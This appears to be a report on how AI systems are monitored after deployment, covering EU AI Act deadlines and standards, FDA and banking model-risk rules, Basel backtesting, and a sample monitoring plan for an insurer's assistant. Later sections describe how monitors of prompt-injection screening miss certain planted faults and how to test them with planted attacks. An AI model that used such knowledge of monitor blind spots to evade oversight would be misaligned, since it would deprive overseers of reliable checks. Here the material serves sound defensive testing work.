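Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
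| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 15 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and formally began to apply in August 2026. However, they concern only high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

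Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. Unless it is intended for a public authority, a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. If the insurer's pricing system went on sale in 2026 and its design never changed, the Act would not require the provider to monitor it, even if its accuracy fell because the population had changed. The amendment's explanation of this exemption leaves unclear whether an update by an outside AI developer counts as a change to the design.

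The amendment also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template three months before the first duties begin. One reason the European Parliament and Council give is that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. This is reasonable for companies whose systems have little in common, but it will make their results harder to compare. Two providers of pricing systems could choose different metrics, sample sizes and intervals, and an authority might be unable to tell which system was performing worse.

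### Duties for general-purpose models

The company that supplies the model in the insurer's assistant has separate duties, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models. They must also give companies that build on these models up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limitations. This information could help the assistant's provider after the model changes, but the Act does not expressly require advance notice of every update.

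Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, protect it against theft and other security threats, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendment did not postpone these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

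A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and, with some exceptions, to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. This is one of the few fixed intervals in any of these documents. But the report covers the risk of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so it need not include how often the model misreads an insurance policy. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

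### EN 18286

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard CEN and CENELEC have published to support the AI Act. It covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. According to the database Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

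CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of a draft from October 2025. The contents list includes clauses on operation and monitoring, suppliers, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. The draft defines monitoring as repeatedly determining the status of a system, process or activity, using inputs that include measurements. This is narrower than Rao and colleagues' definition, which covers any measurement and so could include a single check. The draft also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, while the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations.

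The citation gives providers that follow EN 18286 a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, these are mainly the requirements of Article 17 on quality management. They include a post-market monitoring system and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The presumption does not extend to the accuracy and robustness that Article 15 requires of the system itself, so the provider of the pricing system could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell an inaccurate product. An authority could act on the inaccuracy, but EN 18286 would not help it establish what "appropriate" accuracy means for life insurance.

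Even so, EN 18286 gives an auditor something to check. The European consumer body ANEC, which took part in the drafting, says the standard turns legal requirements into verifiable processes (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). At the insurer's provider, an auditor could ask for the monitoring plan, the name of the person responsible and the record of what happened after the last alarm. The auditor would then catch a provider that did no monitoring, but not one that carefully measured the wrong thing, because in the draft the provider sets its own measurable goals for meeting the regulatory requirements.

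### International standards and European drafts

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation. The organisation has to decide what to monitor, by what method and when, and keep evidence of the results. An auditor can certify that it has made these decisions and follows them, but the standard does not specify what they should be. The European Commission asked for a separate standard, EN 18286, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

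Other ISO/IEC documents are closer to measurement.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Overview published in 2021 and a part on mathematical proof in 2023; a part on statistical methods in preparation in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Testing AI systems | Technical specification with an overview published in 2025; further parts, including one on red teaming, then in preparation |
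| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring classification performance | Technical specification published in 2022; a broader replacement in draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language | In preparation in 2025 |

ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to calculate and report common measures of classifier performance, such as precision. It would suit a system that sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate", but not an assistant that writes paragraphs. ISO/IEC 23282 is more relevant to the assistant. ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural networks in general, but the proof methods in its second part are more useful for the insurer's photo model than for its assistant.

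Logging standards require records that measurements depend on, although they do not measure performance themselves. If the log omits the model version or the retrieved passages, the insurer can't find out later whether a wrong answer came from the model or from an outdated document. CEN's draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is dated July 2026. Another draft European standard, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity and is meant to support the part of Article 15 on attacks. CEN and CENELEC say their wider set of standards will cover cybersecurity, logging and risk management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development.

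Most of the standards that providers would need for Article 15 are therefore unfinished. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, with separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Until it cites standards on those three, following AI standards will not give providers a presumption of conformity with the corresponding requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, provides a partial exception. A system that meets that Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the declaration of conformity covers them.

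### Metrics, thresholds and frequencies

None of the general AI laws and standards now in force sets a metric, an alarm threshold or an interval between checks for drift. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires consistent performance and Article 72 requires data from the whole of a system's life, but a provider could try to satisfy both with either a daily CUSUM chart or a yearly audit. If errors doubled, the daily chart could detect the change within days, while the audit could take almost a year. An authority could argue that a yearly audit was not proportionate to the risk, but it could not cite a required interval.

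The AI Act does not mention hallucination. It treats false output as a matter of accuracy, and providers choose which accuracy metric to declare. The same errors give different rates per claim, per answer and per conversation, so comparing one provider's rate per claim with another's rate per answer would tell a buyer little about which system was better. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, discusses hallucination under the name "confabulation" and suggests ways to manage the risk, but sets no acceptable rate. A finished ISO/IEC 23282 could make results more comparable by standardising measurement, but a general standard for language systems is unlikely to set a limit on wrong answers for a specific use, such as an insurer's.

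The documents contain more methods for robustness, but no general pass mark. ISO/IEC 24029 describes how to prove that a neural network has a stated property, but the user chooses the property and the size of the changes to consider. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, but does not specify how many attempts the tester makes, what the tester knows about the defences or what attack success rate is acceptable. These choices can decide the result, as the attack tests on Claude models showed.

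Most of the numbers these documents set concern reports and records, such as 15 days for an incident report or six months for logs. An authority can check such a deadline without understanding the system. A performance threshold is harder to set because a 4% error rate may be tolerable in an assistant that suggests films but not in one that calculates drug doses. This is a good reason not to set one threshold for all AI, but it does not explain why a provider may leave its own threshold, sample size and interval unstated. Rules for medical devices and banks, which cover narrower uses, are in some respects more specific.

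### The US accord

The United States has no general law comparable to the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

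A participant in the NIST workshops raised the question of why anyone should trust a company to monitor its own compliance. Outside auditors could address that problem, but their effectiveness will depend on what they can inspect and on the standards they apply, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring them. The two deadlines cover appointments and procedures, not measured performance. The commitments apply to model developers, so an auditor might approve OpenAI's controls without learning anything about how an insurer uses an OpenAI model.

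### Disputes over how standards are made

Because a harmonised standard affects who has to prove what, the people who write it have considerable influence over how the law works in practice. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the AI standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that the standards bodies do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and claimed that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests.

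The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her decision of 25 November 2026, recorded in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration by the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, reports that she still asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed. An institution can meet its existing duties even if the process it oversees is hard for outsiders to follow.

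Some of the secrecy is a matter of policy. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes to help more people take part in AI standard-making, notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. Confidentiality may help experts compromise, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out who argued for a weaker requirement.

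The Commission defends the process by saying that it supervises the work and reviews the result. Its officials observe JTC 21 meetings but do not draft the standards, and it checks each finished standard against the Act before citing it. Experts from industry, academia and civil society can apply to join through their national bodies, but attending years of meetings takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than charities.

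In October 2025, a year before the Ombudswoman's request, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the delayed AI standards sooner, including letting some drafts skip the final vote if they passed an earlier one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that they remain committed to "comprehensive, inclusive, and high-quality" standards. Their concern about delay was justified, because the EU later postponed the high-risk duties partly for lack of standards. But skipping a vote removes an opportunity to object, and the update does not address the complaint about unpublished names and minutes.

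Access to finished standards is also disputed. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that two non-profit organisations had requested from the Commission (Euronews, 2024). Standards bodies still sell their documents, including EN 18286. Anyone who wants to check whether an AI system's provider has followed that standard must buy a copy or ask the Commission for access, citing the ruling.

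## What medical and banking rules require

Hospitals and banks used models to predict illness and loan defaults long before general AI standards existed. Their regulators' rules specify in more detail than those standards who should check a model and what has to happen before it changes, but still leave most metrics and thresholds to companies. The EU AI Act lets providers in some regulated sectors fit its monitoring duties into the plans they already have under such rules.

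### Planned changes to medical devices

A company that makes a medical device in the United States generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a maker that wants to retrain its software every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

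FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- a description of each planned change, including how often the maker expects to update the device and whether updates will be automatic
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
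- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. The 2024 text illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns of instability in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
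| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more phones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients about whom data had been scarce | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

The recommendations are not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

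The numbers in the intensive care example are blank. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of cases and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points. If the retrained model detects 450 of 500 cases, its sensitivity is again 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87.4% to 92.6%. The whole interval is above 87%, so the model passes. If it detects 180 of 200 cases, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the interval starts at about 85.8% and the model fails. The maker then has to collect more cases or keep the old version.

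Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up. If each update's sensitivity only had to stay within three percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could reduce it from 90% to 75%.

The FDA also wants makers to keep test data away from developers and to explain how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly. If a maker tries 20 inadequate versions, each with an independent 2.5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

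The guidance is less definite about performance after an update. The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and effectiveness, and suggests they explain how often they will do so, how they will notice when performance declines for particular patient groups, and when they will return to an earlier version. But a maker may also explain why it needs no plan for monitoring real-world performance beyond the general legal controls.

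A change control plan mainly covers changes the maker chooses to make. If a hospital's new scanner makes the AI device less accurate, the plan may not require any action. The maker can partly close this gap by listing drift as a trigger for retraining, an option the FDA mentions.

### The FDA's position on performance in use

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. Its questions include which metrics to use, how to combine human review with automated checks, and what should trigger a closer look. The FDA stated that the request did not propose any change in policy.

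Hospitals worry about the cost of such monitoring. The American Hospital Association responded to the FDA on behalf of nearly 5,000 member organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. A risk-based approach would save effort, but it could miss a low-risk tool whose small errors affect many patients.

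On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten (2026) reports that the paper proposes basing requirements on a device's clinical significance and autonomy. The paper also describes a "competency assessment" before release, modelled on the training of doctors, which would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. After release, makers might have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath the device as well as their own model. Such monitoring would address a weakness in change control plans, since device makers can't plan for updates that an outside AI developer doesn't announce.

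The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It has 26 questions for the public, some about AI agents, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, using 1 million examinations (Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The models may share some errors, so radiologists will still need to judge a sample.

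On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop an evaluation framework. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also advised buyers to decide in advance how to spot a failing device and who may switch it off. The FDA has a detailed procedure for approving planned changes but is still looking for a common way to measure devices in use.

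### Model risk guidance for banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, commonly called SR 11-7. Model risk is the potential for harm, mainly financial, from decisions based on a model's output. Under the guidance, banks should review each model at least once a year and have people with no stake in the result validate it.

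On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several related documents, including guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. The new text, Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the earlier document's three components of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
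- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still performs as expected as products, clients and markets change.

Suppose a bank's model gives 10,000 borrowers an average 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank should expect 200 defaults. If 260 occur, and defaults are independent, the excess is very unlikely to be chance. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so the bank also has to consider whether the economy explains the excess. If the borrowers the model rated riskiest still defaulted most often, the bank may only need to recalibrate the model by raising its forecasts. If the ranking has also failed, the bank may need a new model.

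The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The 2026 version adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised. This appears to give banks more freedom to let a developer's close colleague validate a model. A small bank may have nobody else with the right skills, but a close colleague is more likely to share the developer's assumptions.

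The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still validate the model and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

The 2026 guidance is weaker than its predecessor in some respects. It sets no fixed interval for validation, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But it lets banks concentrate on the models that could do the most damage. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 guidance did not explain how to sort models by risk.

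The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. American Banker (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving banks to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own.

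The guidance could therefore cover only part of a system. If a bank used a language model to summarise loan applications and a conventional model to score the summaries, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the language model. A change in the summaries could still alter the scores, and the bank might not notice until loans began to default.

### Whether monitoring happens and works

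The best-known warning from medicine concerns a model for predicting sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals across the United States. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

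Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. A lower threshold would have missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms, without improving the AUROC. The results come from one health system, and differences in how researchers define sepsis may explain part of the gap. They also don't show that the model had drifted, since it may never have worked well in Michigan. Comparing the model's predictions with local outcomes exposed the problem, which a change control plan would not have done.

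Many hospitals do not make that comparison. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do so, which supports the hospital association's concern about resources. The survey was self-reported, and a hospital that checked a model once is not necessarily monitoring it.

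Makers' surveillance plans may be rarer still. Dolin and colleagues, who argue for statistical tests of deployed systems, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some makers may monitor their tools without publishing a plan, but hospitals can't rely on checks they don't know about.

A hospital that tracks outcomes can still underestimate a model's accuracy, because doctors act on its alerts and prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a model flags 80 of them along with 120 others. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and the share of correct flags appears to be 20% instead of 40%. More effective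 treatment would lower both figures further. The hospital therefore has to record which patients received treatment because of an alert and account for this when it evaluates the model.

Banks have a similar problem, because they learn whether applicants will repay only if they grant the loan. A model that begins to reject reliable applicants may show no rise in defaults. The public also has less evidence about how well banks monitor their models, partly because supervisors keep examination findings confidential. Yurdakul found that practitioners used the population stability index without considering its error rates, which suggests that a bank can monitor regularly and still use a poor test.

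### What transfers to language models

Several of these practices would work for the insurer's assistant. The insurer could decide in advance which changes its staff may make, such as updating the document index, and which need a new review, such as letting the assistant change bank details. It could compare every new version with the one it first released, and have people outside the development team check the results. It could also test any model it buys, as the bank guidance advises, instead of relying on the vendor's figures.

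Checking a new version against acceptance criteria would take a large sample. Suppose the insurer accepts a version only if it can show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the true rate is still 4%, the insurer needs to check roughly 3,000 answers for the version to have a good chance of passing, which takes about 15 days at 200 answers a day. A hospital or bank would need a sample of the same size to apply the same criterion, but it often has thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, whereas the insurer's staff have to judge each new answer.

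The main obstacle to applying medical and banking rules to language models is that the rules suit a narrow task with an outcome that someone eventually records, such as whether a borrower defaulted. An insurer's model may make five statements in one answer about flood cover, and no later event shows whether each was right. The customers who go on to make a claim are not typical of everyone who asked. The insurer therefore has to replace most outcomes analysis with human judgement, and the error rate it measures for the model will depend partly on the grading rules.

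Approving specific planned changes is also harder when the system is a general assistant. A maker can test a sepsis model on the one prediction it makes, but retraining a language model to give shorter answers may also change how it handles tables, refusals and hidden instructions. The insurer can't list all of these effects in advance. If the insurer used a language model only to sort claims into "pay" and "investigate", it could apply the medical and banking methods almost unchanged, provided it also investigated a random sample of the claims marked "pay".

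## What a testable monitoring standard would specify

Banks' trading desks are subject to a monitoring rule that outsiders can check in almost every detail. A bank may use its own model to forecast, each day, the loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Lower forecasts reduce the capital the bank has to hold, which saves it money. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out how to compare such forecasts with results in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Under the committee's current rule, the *Internal models approach*, the supervisor counts exceptions, the days among the last 250 on which the loss exceeded the forecast.

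| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier on the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92, rising with each exception |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the bank may lose permission to use the model |

If a day's figures are missing, that day counts as an exception, so a bank does not benefit from losing data. The bank must also document and explain every exception.

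The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind these limits. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 days but reaches five by chance 10.8% of the time. A model whose losses exceed the forecast on 3% of days stays below five 12.8% of the time. Moving the limit to seven would cut the chance of rejecting the accurate model to 1.4% but raise the chance of passing the inaccurate one to 37.5%. No single limit keeps both errors low, so the committee chose three zones with graded consequences.

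The rule does not set a detection delay. If a model with no recent exceptions began to fail on 3% of days, it would reach its fifth exception after about eight months on average.

### The parts of a checkable requirement

A requirement is checkable if two people with the same records would reach the same verdict. A checkable requirement needs nine parts, shown here with illustrative entries for the insurer.

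| Part | What the requirement has to state | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What counts as a failure, under written grading rules | An answer that misstates the policy in force |
| Population and sample | Which outputs count and how to draw the sample | All answers to customers; 200 a day, drawn at random |
| Baseline | The earlier result, its date and the system version | 80 errors in 2,000 answers at release |
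| Uncertainty | How precise a result must be and who bears the doubt | A 95% interval with every published rate |
| False alarm rate | How often the monitor may raise an alarm when nothing has changed | Once a year on average |
| Detection delay | The longest acceptable delay for a change of a stated size | Five days on average for a rise from 4% to 8% |
| Response | Who must do what after an alarm, and how soon | Staff take over the affected questions the same day |
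| Records | What the company keeps so that others can repeat the calculation | Every sampled answer, grade, alarm and repair |
| Test of the monitor | Which planted faults the monitor must find | Last year's policy, placed in a copy of the index |

A loose definition of the measured quantity can make the rest of the standard useless. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their models on trading results that included fees and commissions. This income can hide losses and let an inaccurate model pass. An inaccurate system could pass in the same way if the insurer counted referrals to staff as correct answers.

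The baseline can be used in two tests, which Dolin and colleagues distinguish. One checks whether performance has fallen from its earlier level, and the other checks it against a fixed minimum. A standard needs both, because an assistant that got 15% of answers wrong at release could go on doing so if the standard tested only for a fall. If it set only a fixed limit of 10%, the insurer's error rate could more than double without an alarm.

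The standard also has to specify whether the insurer must act only when its error rate is clearly above the limit, or must show that the rate is below it. The choice matters when a sample is small. Suppose the limit is 5% and 12 of 200 answers are wrong. The measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be 4%. Under the first rule, the insurer would not have to act. Under the second, even 8 wrong answers out of 200 would be too many. The first rule suits daily alarms, because the second would trigger one almost every day. The second suits the decision to release a new model, when the insurer can wait for more evidence.

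The response should match the fault. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a single feature as possible responses. Any deployer would also need records of more than its error rate to answer the questions that Abbas and colleagues suggest an auditor could ask, including which requests may trigger an action without human approval, how recent the evidence behind an answer must be, and which component decides not to answer.

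### Delay, false alarms and the cost of checking

Each checked answer supplies a little of the evidence needed to raise an alarm. A lower false alarm rate requires more evidence, so the alarm takes longer unless the insurer pays for more checks a day. A small change also takes longer to detect than a large one, because each answer supplies less evidence of it.

Making false alarms rarer takes far fewer extra checks than detecting a smaller rise. If the insurer wants to detect a rise from 4% to 8%, making false alarms ten times rarer takes about 140 more checked answers, less than a day's sample. Halving the size of the rise to be detected roughly quadruples the number of checks. With a guaranteed year between false alarms, detecting a rise to 8% takes about 690 checks, and detecting a rise to 6% takes about 2,500.

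A standard therefore has to set the false alarm rate, the size of the change to be detected and the longest allowed delay together. Otherwise a company could meet a limit on false alarms by never raising an alarm, or a limit on delay by raising one every day. Setting all three also sets a minimum number of checks, whichever method the company uses. If the insurer had to detect a rise to 8% within a week on average, with a guaranteed year between false alarms, it would need to check about 100 answers a day, so a yearly audit could not comply.

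### Testing the monitor with planted faults

A monitor can run for months without working, like the check on the coffee brand's assistant that could respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Testers can discover this by planting faults, because they then know what the monitor should detect and when. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the scans of a small percentage of bags, and at many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

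The planted faults need to vary in kind, because different monitors miss different ones. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) seeded faults in a system that screens AI agents' tool calls for prompt injection. One fault reversed the scores of a screening model, another replaced most of the information in them with noise, and a third left the model intact but stopped the system from acting on its "harmless" verdicts. A monitor of the model's scores was best at finding the first two faults but could not detect the third. Only a test of how the model's verdicts affected the wider system found the third every time.

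Testers can plant faults without rewriting the system. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes interceptors that can delay a response by 15 seconds or alter it as it passes between an agent and its tools, its model or other agents. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes tests that also replace correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones, which cause no error message. These tests generate faults from recorded random seeds, so others can repeat them with the same faults.

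The insurer could test its monitoring at three points:

- For the alarm rule, it can simulate a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% a thousand times and measure the delay. This costs almost nothing.
- For the reviewers, it can mix 100 answers it knows to be wrong into the queue they grade, and count how many they catch.
- For the whole process, it can put last year's flood policy into a copy of the system that serves no customers, send the copy's answers to the reviewers, and time how long the responsible person takes to act. If 20 such drills all succeed, the true success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

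Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the faults, since the team might choose easy ones. The faults also have to look real. Some of the images that airports use to test screeners contain visible flaws, and a screener who learns to spot those flaws may still miss a real weapon.

### A plan for the insurer

The thresholds in this plan are illustrative, and another deployer would need different ones.

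| Risk | Metric | Daily sample | Alarm rule | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the questions | Each topic's share of questions, compared with the same season | All 20,000 questions | Any topic's weekly share moves by more than 5 percentage points | Data analyst | Check 100 of the least familiar questions before changing anything |
| Drift in the system | Regression questions newly wrong, minus those newly right | 500 fixed questions, sent by the same route as customers' questions | A difference of at least 14 on two days running | Engineering lead | Ask the provider what changed; restore the last tested combination or switch to the second model |
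| Error | Share of answers that are wrong under the policies in force | 200 answers drawn at random | CUSUM total above 11.2, or at least 330 errors in a 30-day block of 6,000 answers | Head of customer service | Find the affected topic and send its questions to staff until a repair passes the regression set |
| Hallucination | Share of answers with a claim that the retrieved passages don't support | The same 200 answers | At least 154 of the week's 1,400 answers (11%) | Manager of the policy documents | Inspect the index and the search; refer the affected kind of question to staff |
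| Attack | Share of planted attacks caught; success rate in attack tests | All requests, plus 10 planted attacks with the tools disconnected | Fewer than 80 of 100 planted attacks caught, or any success that moves money or reveals a claim | Head of security | Disconnect the tool, pause affected payments, search the logs and add the attack to the fixed suite |

The attack tests run after changes to the system and at least every three months. The hallucination rule uses an assumed baseline in which 8.5% of answers over the first 30 days contained an unsupported claim. An automatic detector could flag other doubtful answers for staff, but these flags do not trigger an alarm here because the detector's specificity may change.

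The plan would detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% in 3.4 days on average. A rise to 6% would trigger the 30-day test about 95% of the time. The rules for error, hallucination and planted attacks would together raise about two false alarms a year, even if the baselines were near the top of their plausible ranges (4.9% of answers wrong and 9.2% with unsupported claims).

The plan would almost certainly miss a fault that raised the error rate to 4.8%, which would add 160 wrong answers a day. It could also miss serious harm to a small group. If 2% of questions came from customers writing in a second language, and half of the answers to them were wrong, the overall error rate would still be just 4.9%. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on failures should hold for each affected group as well as on average. In this example, checking 20 answers a month from the group would be enough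 to expose the problem. Smaller gaps would take many more checks, and Dolin and colleagues list finer subgroups among the competing uses for a limited number of labels.

Checking the 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours a day. Reviewing attack alerts takes another 11 hours if the insurer uses the two-stage classifier that produces about 100 false alerts a day. Monitoring would therefore occupy nearly four people.

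### Common limits or limits for each use

The trading rule is a strong precedent for common numerical limits. Every bank faces the same limit of four exceptions, so supervisors can compare banks, and no bank can choose an easier one. The Basel Committee also sets a common limit for individual trading desks. A desk can no longer use its risk model to set its capital if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic comparing the model's results with those from the bank's own pricing exceeds 0.12 over 250 days.

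Bajaj proposes the same failure limit for all language models in a given class of use. Each failure is weighted by severity, from 0.5 for a minor one to 3 for a critical one. The limit per 1,000 requests is 1 weighted failure for systems that make critical decisions, 5 for customer-facing systems, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The insurer's assistant gives 40 wrong answers per 1,000 requests. Even if all were minor, the weighted total would be 20, four times the limit for customer-facing systems.

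Bajaj says regulated practice informed these limits, but the paper does not derive them from measured harm. An example also puts a credit system at 50% of its limit, although the published formula gives 5%. Readers can at least find this mistake because the formula is public, whereas they could not check a company's undisclosed judgement that its failures are "acceptable".

Abbas and colleagues would set a separate limit for each kind of failure in each deployment, because the same error rate can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. For severe harms, the limit would be a maximum probability that no saving elsewhere could justify exceeding. Because an operator gains from loose limits, they want other parties to help set them and the reasons to be made public.

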